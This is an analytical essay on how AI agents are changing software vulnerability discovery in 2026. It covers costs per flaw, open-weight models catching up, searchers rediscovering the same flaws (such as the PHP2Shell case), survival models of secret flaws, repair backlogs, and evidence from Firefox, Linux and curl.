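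Anthropic wrote that many of the flaws had been in the code for ten or twenty years, and that the oldest had been there for 27. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and its developers have since fixed it. Earlier searchers had already removed the flaws they could find, so a new kind of searcher starts with the ones they missed.

Human review and patching now limit the pace. A reviewer reproduces each flaw, rates its severity again, checks whether a fix already exists and reports it to the maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, held back hundreds of possible Linux flaws because he had not yet checked them and did not want to leave that work to the kernel's maintainers.

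### What a finding costs

The most useful cost figure comes from a single large search of the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a pipeline in which "scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws, and later stages validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. One run cost $1.2 million at the prices customers pay for model use and produced 948 validated flaws, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built working exploits for the flaws.

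Ablon and Bogart's estimate for a typical human exploit was about $30,000 in labour, or 23 times as much. Their figure left out failed searches, whereas OpenAI's total for the whole run should include them. But OpenAI's figure leaves out the cost of the engineers who built the pipeline, any earlier trial runs and the time Linux maintainers spend reviewing the results. These flaws are also worth less than many of the exploits in the human collection, because an attacker needs an account on the computer before using one. The model was also unreleased, so outsiders could not have bought the same search.

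Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows why the cost of failed runs matters. The company ran its agents on the system about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found could knock a machine offline, and the runs also produced several dozen lesser findings. An average run cost less than $20, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find that flaw, so anyone looking for it would have had to budget for all thousand runs, or a good part of them.

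Other published prices cover only part of the work. APNIC reports that an investigation costs about $150 with Anthropic's Opus model or $30 with the smaller Sonnet, whether or not it finds anything. If one in ten investigations found a real flaw, finding each flaw would cost $1,500 with Opus or $300 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, needed almost three times as many tokens to reach the same conclusion, but cost about as much as Sonnet because each token was cheaper.

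The lowest cost figure comes from work on the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws automatically. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by the security firm RunSybil whose title gives a cost of $600 for reproducing top results from the contest with models that anyone can access. But the organisers had planted flaws in open-source programs for the contest, so a searcher there knows there is something to find, which nobody knows in advance about an ordinary program.

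None of these prices includes human review, which can cost as much as the search. At the $150,000 salary that Ablon and Bogart assumed, an expert costs about $600 per working day before overheads, so two days spent checking and reporting a flaw would cost roughly what OpenAI paid to find it, exploit it and write a patch. Attackers can skip most of that work because they don't need to write a report or a patch, and they can check an exploit by trying it. The published prices are therefore closer to an attacker's costs than to a defender's.

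### How quickly the ability spreads

Most of the strongest results come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately without these controls, so it matters how long open-weight models take to catch up.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. On a simulated attack on a company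 network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the results on them as weaker evidence because it had few such networks.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it matched. These comparisons leave out the harder tasks, where a cheap model may need many more attempts or fail.

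The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a harder test, ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a complete attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI reported that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its refusals.

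Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and then, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released them under a permissive licence. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months, but judging by the browser test, it took about three.

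Other estimates of the delay are longer. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues got about eight from scores on twelve security benchmarks. When they instead dated the first documented use on real software, open-weight models were about ten months behind the first system able to search unattended, and about 14 months behind at an expert's level of precision. They treat these as upper limits because a model may be able to do something long before anyone tries it and publishes the result.

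Closed models also keep improving while open ones catch up. OpenAI found that stronger models find more flaws in Linux, so a defender with access to the newest closed model can probably find some flaws several months before open models can. This helps only if the defender can fix them in that time.

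## Do searchers who use AI find the same flaws?

A secret flaw loses its value once someone else finds and reports it, so how long it stays secret depends on how often separate searchers find the same flaws. There are good reasons to expect that AI could either increase or reduce this overlap.

People who search with AI mostly choose from a handful of models, connect them to the same memory checkers and point them at the same popular programs. Agents are also best at finding flaws they can easily confirm, so different agents should tend to find the same ones. They may even start from the same clues, because anyone can give an agent the same past advisories. Calif, a security firm, prepared an agent to audit the programming language PHP by giving it about 20 advisories on one type of mistake, in which the program frees a piece of memory but keeps a reference to it. Human researchers had been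 finding this mistake in PHP since at least 2015, and it persisted through a rewrite of PHP's core engine.

On the other hand, a language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same code can soon be examining different files and pursuing different suspicions. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD were unpredictable in this way. If a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and two searchers find a and b of them at random, they will share about a × b / N. Two searchers who each find 50 flaws out of 5,000 would share half a flaw on average, and most such pairs would share none.

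The search method probably matters too. In PentesterLab's test, only the script that made a model read every file was reliable. If that one test is typical, two people who each have a model read every file in a program will find mostly the same flaws, but two people who let their agents choose where to look will not.

### What the overlap between two searches can show

To test these expectations, researchers need several separate searches of the same code and a complete list of what each one found. They can then estimate the total number of flaws by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose ecologists catch 100 fish, tag them, put them back and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have tags, it included a fifth of the tagged fish and so presumably a fifth of all the fish, which puts the total at about 500. Similarly, two searches that find 100 flaws each,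 with 20 in common, suggest a total of 100 × 100 / 20, or 500. With so few in common, chance alone makes the estimate rough, and the 95% range runs from about 325 to 645.

The calculation assumes that a flaw found in the first search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. That is seldom true, because some flaws are easier to find than others, and searchers who use the same model presumably find the same ones easy. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of being found in any one search, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, a search finds 50 of each kind, and two searches share about 25 easy flaws and two or three hard ones. The formula then gives a total of 364, but the program has 1,100. Correlated searches therefore make a program seem to have fewer flaws than it does, and a large overlap is poor evidence that few flaws are left.

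A third search can expose the problem. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the searches were independent, the third search would be equally likely to find a flaw that both earlier searches found and a flaw that only the first found. In the example, it would find about 46% of the flaws that both found but only 21% of those that only the first found. A gap like that would be evidence that searchers converge, while similar rates would support random sampling.

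Overlap can also be misleadingly small. If two teams divide a program between them, or the maker fixes the flaws the first team found before the second team starts, their lists will have little in common and the formula will overestimate the total. Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched the Linux kernel, so their lists are an obvious first comparison, but any flaw the maintainers fixed before the second search could not appear on the later list.

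Researchers also disagree about whether searching ever depletes the supply of flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits.

### PHP2Shell

The most prominent collision of 2026 involved PHP, which runs about 70% of websites by some estimates. On 21 October its developers fixed two related flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. In one, a request that reaches PHP's memory limit at a specific moment leaves behind half-prepared data that PHP later treats as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists affected versions as far back as PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012.

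According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed signs of the first flaw, the memory-limit problem, in 2024 while fixing something an outside audit had found. Nobody could show a working attack, every possible fix had drawbacks, and work stalled repeatedly over months. Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. OpenAI sent further ways of attacking the flaw on 18 September. Three parties thus reported the flaw within 13 days, though it had been in the code for up to 14 years.

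Calif and OpenAI were probably not independent searchers. Calif was working under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the programme gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models, so the two may well have been running similar models on the same program in the same weeks. Krazit also writes that OpenAI and Wiz "later verified" Calif's discovery, whereas the Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent. Wiz's report is better evidence that separate searchers find the same flaws.

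There is also some evidence against overlap. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact of the problem clear. The earlier scan presumably either missed the flaw or did not show how dangerous it was. Sudden collisions over old flaws are not new, as Heartbleed showed, but the trigger may be. Human searchers used to converge after a famous flaw drew attention to a piece of code, and now the release of a stronger model may lead searchers to converge on many programs at once.

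A fourth party, the software supplier Chainguard, also found the flaws after a hint. In an account relayed in *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, and his team found the same flaws that night with a frontier model. Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security, concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". Someone searching a program usually doesn't know whether it contains a serious flaw and may give up after a few failed runs. Because of the hint, Chainguard's team knew that PHP contained one and had reason to keep searching.

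Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before the embargo ended. Amazon's threat intelligence team, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), recorded an attempt on 17 October, 67 days after the first report and four days before the fix. The target was one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract and record attacks. The attempt came through an anonymising network, and Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked.

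The attacker may have found the flaw independently, but a leak is at least as likely. By then, knowledge of the flaw had spread well beyond its finders. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) shows that PHP had reserved the CVE numbers on 12 October. The numbers began circulating online on 20 October, and OffSeq's decoys received the first request resembling an exploit about seven hours later. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the flaw before attackers did. The dates fit this, though an attacker who used the flaw quietly before August might have left no trace.

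### Whose searches overlap

When two defenders find the same flaw, much of the second one's work is wasted. Bug bounty programs usually pay only for the first valid report, and the software's maker has to read both. PHP's security team uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service, to spot reports that reach the same root cause from different directions, but a person still decides every case.

Duplicates also grow faster than the number of searchers. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each searcher has a 1% chance of finding any one of them. Ten searchers will send in about 100 reports, about four of them duplicates. Twenty searchers will send in about 200 with 18 duplicates, and forty will send in about 400 with 69. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a real case in which the pandemic brought more people to a bug bounty platform and duplicate valid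 reports increased disproportionately.

Makers still gain from having many searchers because researchers and attackers are racing to find the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues modelled how this race changes when platforms make reporting harder, for example by charging deposits to discourage AI-written spam. Attackers never file reports, so the rules burden only researchers. In the model's standard setting, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs nothing, the maker's expected costs then rise by about 9% because attackers find more of the flaws first. As reviewing becomes more expensive, this increase shrinks and eventually becomes a saving. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why a maker may want to accept some duplicate reports.

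Each extra finder also makes an embargo harder to keep, as Moussouris points out. After the CVE numbers leaked, PHP announced that it would release the fix a day early. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its proof of concept. Chainguard, which had received the patch under embargo, then published software containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc said he acted because attacks had begun. The Foundation called Chainguard's release a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit.

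When two attackers find the same flaw, by contrast, neither reports it, so it stays open and there are more victims. As with human searchers, nobody can count these cases directly. Amazon saw what looked like several separate attackers trying PHP2Shell in the twelve hours before the fix, but the CVE numbers and Calif's video were already public, so they may all have been following the same clues.

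An attacker's secret exploit lasts only until a defender finds the flaw it uses. In 2026 a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used an AI model to build a chain of WordPress flaws, known as wp2shell, that let an attacker run code on a site. The company describes the work as a $25 experiment. Attackers turned out to have been exploiting one of the flaws for two months. The researcher chose where to look, directed the model and checked its results, but he did not need to know about the attacks to find the flaw. If the PHP2Shell attacker of 17 October had found the PHP2Shell flaw independently, it would be a second example of attackers and defenders finding the same flaw, this time with the defenders first.

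### Is there a rediscovery rate for AI?

Neither PHP2Shell nor wp2shell provides a rediscovery rate to compare with the older estimate of 5% to 20% within three months. Calculating a rate requires counting all the flaws that searchers found, including those that only one of them found, and the rediscoveries that make news are a biased sample.

Report queues don't show how often searchers who use AI find the same flaws, either. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that the team published 15 CVE records and closed 106 reports between 1 July and mid-October. The 106 include duplicates as well as reports that described no real vulnerability or that the team could not reproduce. Oyama and colleagues mention that Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, but the platforms blame much of their extra volume on low-quality submissions. Lbath and colleagues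 still cite the RAND study's rate of 5.7% a year, which describes human searchers.

For a flaw in popular software that a memory checker can confirm, the top of the older range of rediscovery rates now looks more like a minimum. Searchers use similar models and choose the same targets, and a hint can be enough for a skilled team to find the flaw overnight. This is a judgement based on a few cases. For logic flaws and neglected programs, the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to raise or lower the older figures.

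## How much does cheaper search shorten the time a flaw stays hidden?

Nobody has yet measured how often searchers who use AI find the same flaws. We can still use older rates for human searchers to estimate what would happen if searching became ten or a hundred times as productive. The simplest calculation assumes that every flaw has the same constant chance of being found each month. The answer changes once we account for some flaws being harder to find than others, programmers adding new ones, and software makers being able to fix only a limited number at a time.

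### If every flaw were equally easy to find

If secret flaws become public at a constant rate, Ablon and Bogart's average life of 6.9 years implies that each has a 13.5% chance of becoming public in any year. So 86.5% stay secret for one year and 75% for two. After t years, the share still secret is exp(-λt), where the discovery rate λ is 1 divided by the average life, or about 0.145 a year. Half of the flaws have become public after ln 2/λ, or 4.8 years. That is close to the 5.07 years on Ablon and Bogart's survival curve, which they drew without assuming a constant rate.

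The discovery rate λ rises in proportion to the amount of searching, as long as the searchers work independently. Ten equally skilled people find a given flaw at ten times the rate of one, and so does one person whose agents search ten times as much.

| Discovery rate | Average time secret | Median time secret | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate (λ = 0.145) | 6.9 years | 4.8 years | 48% |
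| Ten times the human rate | 252 days | 174 days | 0.07% |
| A hundred times the human rate | 25 days | 17 days | practically none |

The NSA had about an even chance of keeping a flaw like EternalBlue secret for five years at the human rate of discovery, but its chance would have been about one in 1,400 at ten times that rate.

By the same formula, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day embargo is 1 - exp(-λ × 90/365). Ablon and Bogart's yearly collision rate of 5.7% corresponds to a λ of 0.059. The result depends heavily on which human figure one starts from.

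| Human figure | Chance within 90 days | At ten times the rate | At a hundred times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (an old, mixed stock of exploits) | 1.4% | 13.5% | 76% |
| 13.5% a year (from the 6.9-year average life) | 3.5% | 30% | 97% |
| 9.5% in three months (flaws reported in Chrome) | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

The multipliers of ten and a hundred are assumptions, because nobody has measured how much AI has raised the discovery rate for any program's flaws. One hint is that OpenAI's agents found Linux flaws for about one twenty-third of BUSBY's labour cost per exploit. If total spending stayed the same, λ would rise 23-fold. But spending rarely stays the same when a price falls this sharply. Some people will search far more, and many programs will still get no attention.

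A single multiplier is also too simple because agents are better at finding some kinds of flaws than others. Suppose half of a secret collection is memory flaws and half is logic flaws, and AI makes the memory flaws a hundred times easier to find but doesn't help with the logic flaws. The median time a flaw stays secret would fall from 4.8 years to 86 days, a twentyfold cut. The average would fall only by half, to about 3.5 years, and 43% of the collection would still be secret after a year. Quoting only the median would mislead the owner of a logic flaw, which would stay secret as long as before.

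### Why the flaws that remain are the hard ones

Even among flaws of the same kind, some are much easier to find than others. This variation alone could explain why 21% of BUSBY's new flaws became public in their first year and far fewer in each later year.

Suppose that 15 out of 100 flaws are easy to find, each with an 80% chance of being found in a given year, and the other 85 are hard, with a 10% chance. In the first year searchers find 12 easy flaws and eight or nine hard ones, or about 21% of the total. They find about 13% of the remaining flaws in the second year and 11% in the third. The rate falls because most of the easy flaws are gone, although each remaining flaw is as easy to find as before. An estimate of λ based on flaws already found is therefore too high for the ones still hidden.

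In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this effect by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They rescaled their records rather than running thousands of machines at once, so a crash that took one machine 64 minutes to find counted as taking 64 machines one minute. This leaves out the overhead of coordinating the machines, so a real search would scale somewhat worse.

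Adding machines can greatly shorten the time needed to find the same flaws. One machine took an average of five hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of known flaws, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. But each additional flaw found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it.

Böhme and Falk give the example of Google, which at the time ran its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines have stopped finding new flaws, so Google uses a hundred times as many for a month and finds five critical ones. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker running the same fuzzers would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more in a month. At that rate, each doubling of the attacker's machines yields less than one new flaw on average.

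Trying more inputs brings diminishing returns because flaws differ enormously in how rare their triggering inputs are. If a share p of all inputs triggers a flaw, the probability that a fuzzer finds it within n random inputs is 1 - (1 - p)^n. Suppose a program has five flaws that are each triggered by one input in a thousand, five by one in ten thousand, and so on up to one in a trillion. After a billion inputs, the fuzzer has found nearly all the flaws triggered by at least one input in a hundred million. Ten times as many inputs would find about five more flaws, and a hundred times as many would find about ten more.

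How easily a fuzzer finds a flaw varies widely between real programs. In Böhme and Falk's 20-second searches, a single machine found the flaw in c-ares in all 20 runs, but even with the largest number of machines they modelled, the fuzzer never found the flaws in harfbuzz and lcms.

Cheaper search affects secret flaws and undiscovered flaws differently. If someone found a secret flaw with an ordinary search and a widely available tool, the time other users of that tool need to find it falls in proportion to how much they search. The tenfold and hundredfold rows in the tables apply best to that case. Most undiscovered flaws are beyond the reach of current searches, and ten times as much of the same searching would uncover only some of them. A software maker who searches first and fixes what turns up therefore leaves little for an attacker with the same tool and budget.

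Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers, which pick inputs largely at random, whereas an AI agent reads the code. Repeated runs of one model probably have diminishing returns too, since the flaws that are easiest for that model turn up first. A new model adds more than extra runs of the old one would, because a flaw that random inputs would almost never trigger may be obvious to a model that reads code well.

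Mozilla describes such a case in Firefox. A web page could corrupt the browser's layout data by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table in which one cell had a row span of zero, a value with a special meaning. Fuzzers missed the flaw for years, even though an extremely small page can trigger it. A new model can therefore sharply raise λ for flaws that all earlier searches missed.

### New code and slow repairs

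So far the calculations have covered only flaws that already exist, but programmers add more with every release. Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year and each hidden flaw has a λ of 0.1. The number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000, because searchers then find 100 a year (0.1 × 1,000), as many as programmers add. Each flaw stays hidden for ten years on average.

If search becomes ten times as productive, λ rises to 1 and searchers begin finding flaws at a pace of 1,000 a year. Discoveries then slow as the supply shrinks, until searchers are again finding 100 a year. By then only 100 flaws are hidden at any time, and the average one stays hidden for a year. A large rise in discoveries is therefore a temporary effect of searching old code with a better tool. In the long run, searchers find as many flaws each year as programmers introduce, and faster search reduces how many are hidden and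 for how long.

The maker still has to fix the flaws that searchers find. In the table below, its staff can fix 150 a year, which was more than enough before the search sped up.

| Time since search sped up | Found that year | Hidden at year's end | Known but unfixed | All open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| First year | 669 | 431 | 519 | 950 |
| Second year | 309 | 222 | 678 | 900 |
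| Third year | 177 | 145 | 705 | 850 |
| Fourth year | 128 | 117 | 683 | 800 |

The number of open flaws falls by only 50 a year, because the maker fixes 150 and programmers add 100. Searching a hundred times faster would not change that. While there is a backlog, better searching only turns hidden flaws into known ones. In this example the backlog takes about 18 years to clear, but it would take about four and a half if the maker could fix 300 flaws a year.

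The extra searching still has some value, because a maker that knows of 700 flaws can fix the most dangerous ones first. But it leaves users no safer from an attacker with the same tools, who can find the flaws in the backlog as easily as the maker did.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to an organisation with many connected computer systems. Each system has a supply of hidden flaws, which grows as staff install new code and make configuration mistakes. AI multiplies the discovery rate by a factor k. Findings worth acting on join a queue, which staff can clear only at a limited pace. At first, the queue grows if k exceeds the yearly repair capacity divided by the yearly number of such findings at the old speed. In the example above, that threshold is 150/100, so any k above 1.5 creates a backlog. In the long run, staff can keep up only if their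 average capacity exceeds the average number of new findings.

In Faghani's model, an overload also makes reviewers worse at choosing which flaws to repair. L is the number of findings divided by the number that reviewers can properly assess. When L is above 1, the quality of their sorting is 1/(1 + γ(L - 1)), where γ measures how badly an overload affects them. If γ is 1 and reviewers receive twice as many findings as they can properly assess, the quality falls by half, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones.

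Faster exploit writing also leaves systems open to attack for longer. If a repair takes 30 days and an attacker needs 22 days to write an exploit, which was BUSBY's median, the system is exposed for eight days. If an agent writes the exploit ten times as fast, the system is exposed for almost 28 days.

Faghani simulated how break-ins spread through networks of 260 systems. In one network, where a few hubs connect most systems, he assumed that AI sped up discovery eightfold and compared defences using a risk score, which is lower when fewer important systems are compromised. Doubling the repair capacity gave a score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. In his abstract, he reports the opposite for hub-dominated networks, that separating systems can do more than faster repair. He did not calibrate the inputs to a real organisation, so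 the scores are weak evidence for either defence.

Makers can also remove flaws without finding them, and Faghani's model has a separate term for this. Programmers had unknowingly removed 21 of BUSBY's flaws by rewriting the code around them. In 2026 the Linux maintainers deleted a group of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of telephone connection. TechSpot reports that this code contained dozens of recorded flaws. Deletion uses little of a maker's repair capacity and removes even flaws that no tool can yet find.

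### Do flaws run out?

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse enough that each repair noticeably reduces what attackers can find, or so plentiful that finding one more is hardly worth the effort. The same year Dan Geer, a security specialist, proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for flaws and publish all the ones it bought, a plan that makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

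Theory cannot settle this question for any particular program. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) approaches it through the halting problem, the mathematical result that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. For similar reasons, no tool can determine for every program whether it is free of flaws, though it may be possible to prove that one carefully written program has no flaws of a given kind.

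The alternative is to track discoveries in a fixed body of old code. If people fix each flaw they find and add no new ones, discoveries should become rarer as fewer flaws remain. The two conflicting studies of depletion that Lbath and colleagues cite both took this approach.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* used ICAT, a US government database of flaws, to track four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws. None showed a statistically significant slowdown in the rate at which flaws were found. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

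He estimated that half of any group of flaws is found within 2.5 years, but he did so by pooling all the flaws, which exaggerates how fast the supply shrinks because recent programs cannot yet have old flaws. He concluded that the supply might not be shrinking at all, in which case finding flaws was doing little to improve software.

He also gave a condition for when reporting a flaw reduces harm:

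p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Whether a finder should report a flaw depends partly on the chance that attackers would otherwise find it themselves. It also depends on how the cost of the secret attacks that would come before a public fix compares with the cost of the attacks that follow one. If the secret attacks cost half as much as the public ones, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance is above two-thirds. At a collision rate of 5.7% a year, the chance reaches only 25% over five years, so the finder should keep quiet. With ten times as much searching, it reaches 95%, and the finder should report the flaw. Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone therefore depended on slow searching, even if he was right about the supply of flaws.

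Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws through the system's complete record of code changes, which gave them much better dates than Rescorla's. Reports of flaws already present in the May 1998 release fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second, and the expected time between reports rose from about 20 days to about 42. The decline was real but slow, since half of the reported flaws from that release had lasted at least 2.6 years.

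Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted well. In that model, the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time, much like Böhme and Falk's rule for fuzzers. The model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of 2005.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Fewer reports could mean that fewer flaws were left or that searchers had lost interest, and more reports could mean more searchers. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 reports of flaws in Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A steady flow of fixes may therefore reflect a steady number of staff.

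In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from release to release. New code did not consistently have fewer flaws per line, so the improvement came mainly from fixing old code. Half of the flaws lasted more than 477 days in OpenBSD and more than 308 days in Firefox. Shi and colleagues could count only flaws found by 2020, and they warned that the most recent releases probably had more.

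Such counts can miss a lot. In 2026, Anthropic's agents found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been there for nearly the whole period that Shi and colleagues studied. Ozment and Schechter measured a real decline, but only in the flaws that people and tools of that time could find. Depletion therefore has to be judged separately for each generation of tools.

### Firefox, Linux and curl in 2026

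Firefox is the clearest example of what happens when a better tool is used on old code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, then 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Schneier reposted Mozilla's announcement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) and called 271 an extraordinary number.

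Those 271 flaws made up most of April's total. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the flaws it described was 15 years old and another was 20.

Mozilla built the process before it had the model. In early 2026, its engineers connected agents to their existing fuzzing systems and gave each agent a single file to search. They essentially told the agent that this part of the code contained a flaw and asked it to find the flaw and build a test that triggered it. That instruction may keep an agent from giving up early, as the hint about PHP did for Chainguard's team. Other parts of the process remove duplicates, sort the findings and track the repairs. The engineers could switch to a stronger model with little effort,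 but the repairs took much more work, and over 100 people contributed code to them.

These counts give a rough estimate of the missing multiplier. When search speeds up, discoveries should at first rise by the same factor as λ, because the supply of hidden flaws has not yet had time to shrink. Firefox's April total was 14 to 21 times its usual monthly figure. The rise in the Linux kernel was smaller, about fourfold. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) gives about 500 recorded flaws per release from version 6.9 until version 7.0, when the count jumped to roughly 1,200. Version 7.2 had nearly 2,000.

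A multiplier between four and 20 would cut the median time that a flaw stays secret from 4.8 years to between three and 14 months. This is a guess based on two heavily searched open-source programs, and it could be too high or too low. Mozilla's figure includes a concentrated effort by its own staff that it may not sustain, and the Linux figure includes many minor flaws. Neither figure covers programs that nobody has scanned or attackers who search in private.

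Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was much more confident. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Mozilla's argument, which the Linux news site LWN reprinted, is that attackers have an advantage as long as people can find flaws that machines miss, because an attacker can spend months of expensive effort on a single flaw. Attackers lose that advantage if machines can find everything that people can.

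This answers an older argument by Ross Anderson, which Rescorla discusses. Anderson held that many hard-to-find flaws favour the attacker, who needs only one while the defender has to find them all. If a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and the defender fixes 100 chosen at random, there is still a 90% chance that the next one an attacker finds is unfixed. If the defender fixes 900, the chance falls to 10%.

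Cheap search makes the second case possible only if the maker fixes flaws about as fast as its agents find them, which Mozilla managed in April but many others could not. Attackers must also lack a better model than the maker used, since a stronger one can reopen the gap that Mozilla describes.

Mozilla also benefited from a defence that does not depend on finding flaws. Researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox, which confines web pages, by tampering with the shared templates from which the browser builds its objects. Mozilla had made these templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each escape route separately. In its agents' logs, Mozilla found many attempts to escape this way that the change had blocked.

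Mozilla says it has not yet found all of Firefox's old flaws. It plans to have agents check each change as programmers add it. In the earlier example, with 100 new flaws a year and a λ of 1, catching 80 of them before release each year would leave about 20 hidden flaws in the long run instead of 100. The maker would also have far fewer flaws to fix after release.

Linux developers have seen the same rise in the reports they receive. Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's security mailing list, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was receiving five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Duplicate reports had also started to arrive every day, which he said had never happened before.

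In May a kernel developer asked whether a new rule for handling such reports could be temporary, since a codebase can hold only a finite number of bugs. Tarreau replied in the thread, *Documentation*, that the team regularly updated its rules and did not need to decide yet. Any one version does have a finite number of flaws, but the kernel has about 40 million lines of code and gains more with every release. The increase in reports will be temporary only if maintainers fix flaws faster than programmers add them and if models stop improving. As of version 7.2, the number of flaws per release was still rising.

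In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, suggested a way to tell when a program is running out of flaws. He argued that if tools can find nearly everything, they should soon be finding only recent mistakes, so the age of newly reported flaws should fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too. On 30 April he found that neither had started to fall in curl and concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs. He acknowledged that one project is weak evidence.

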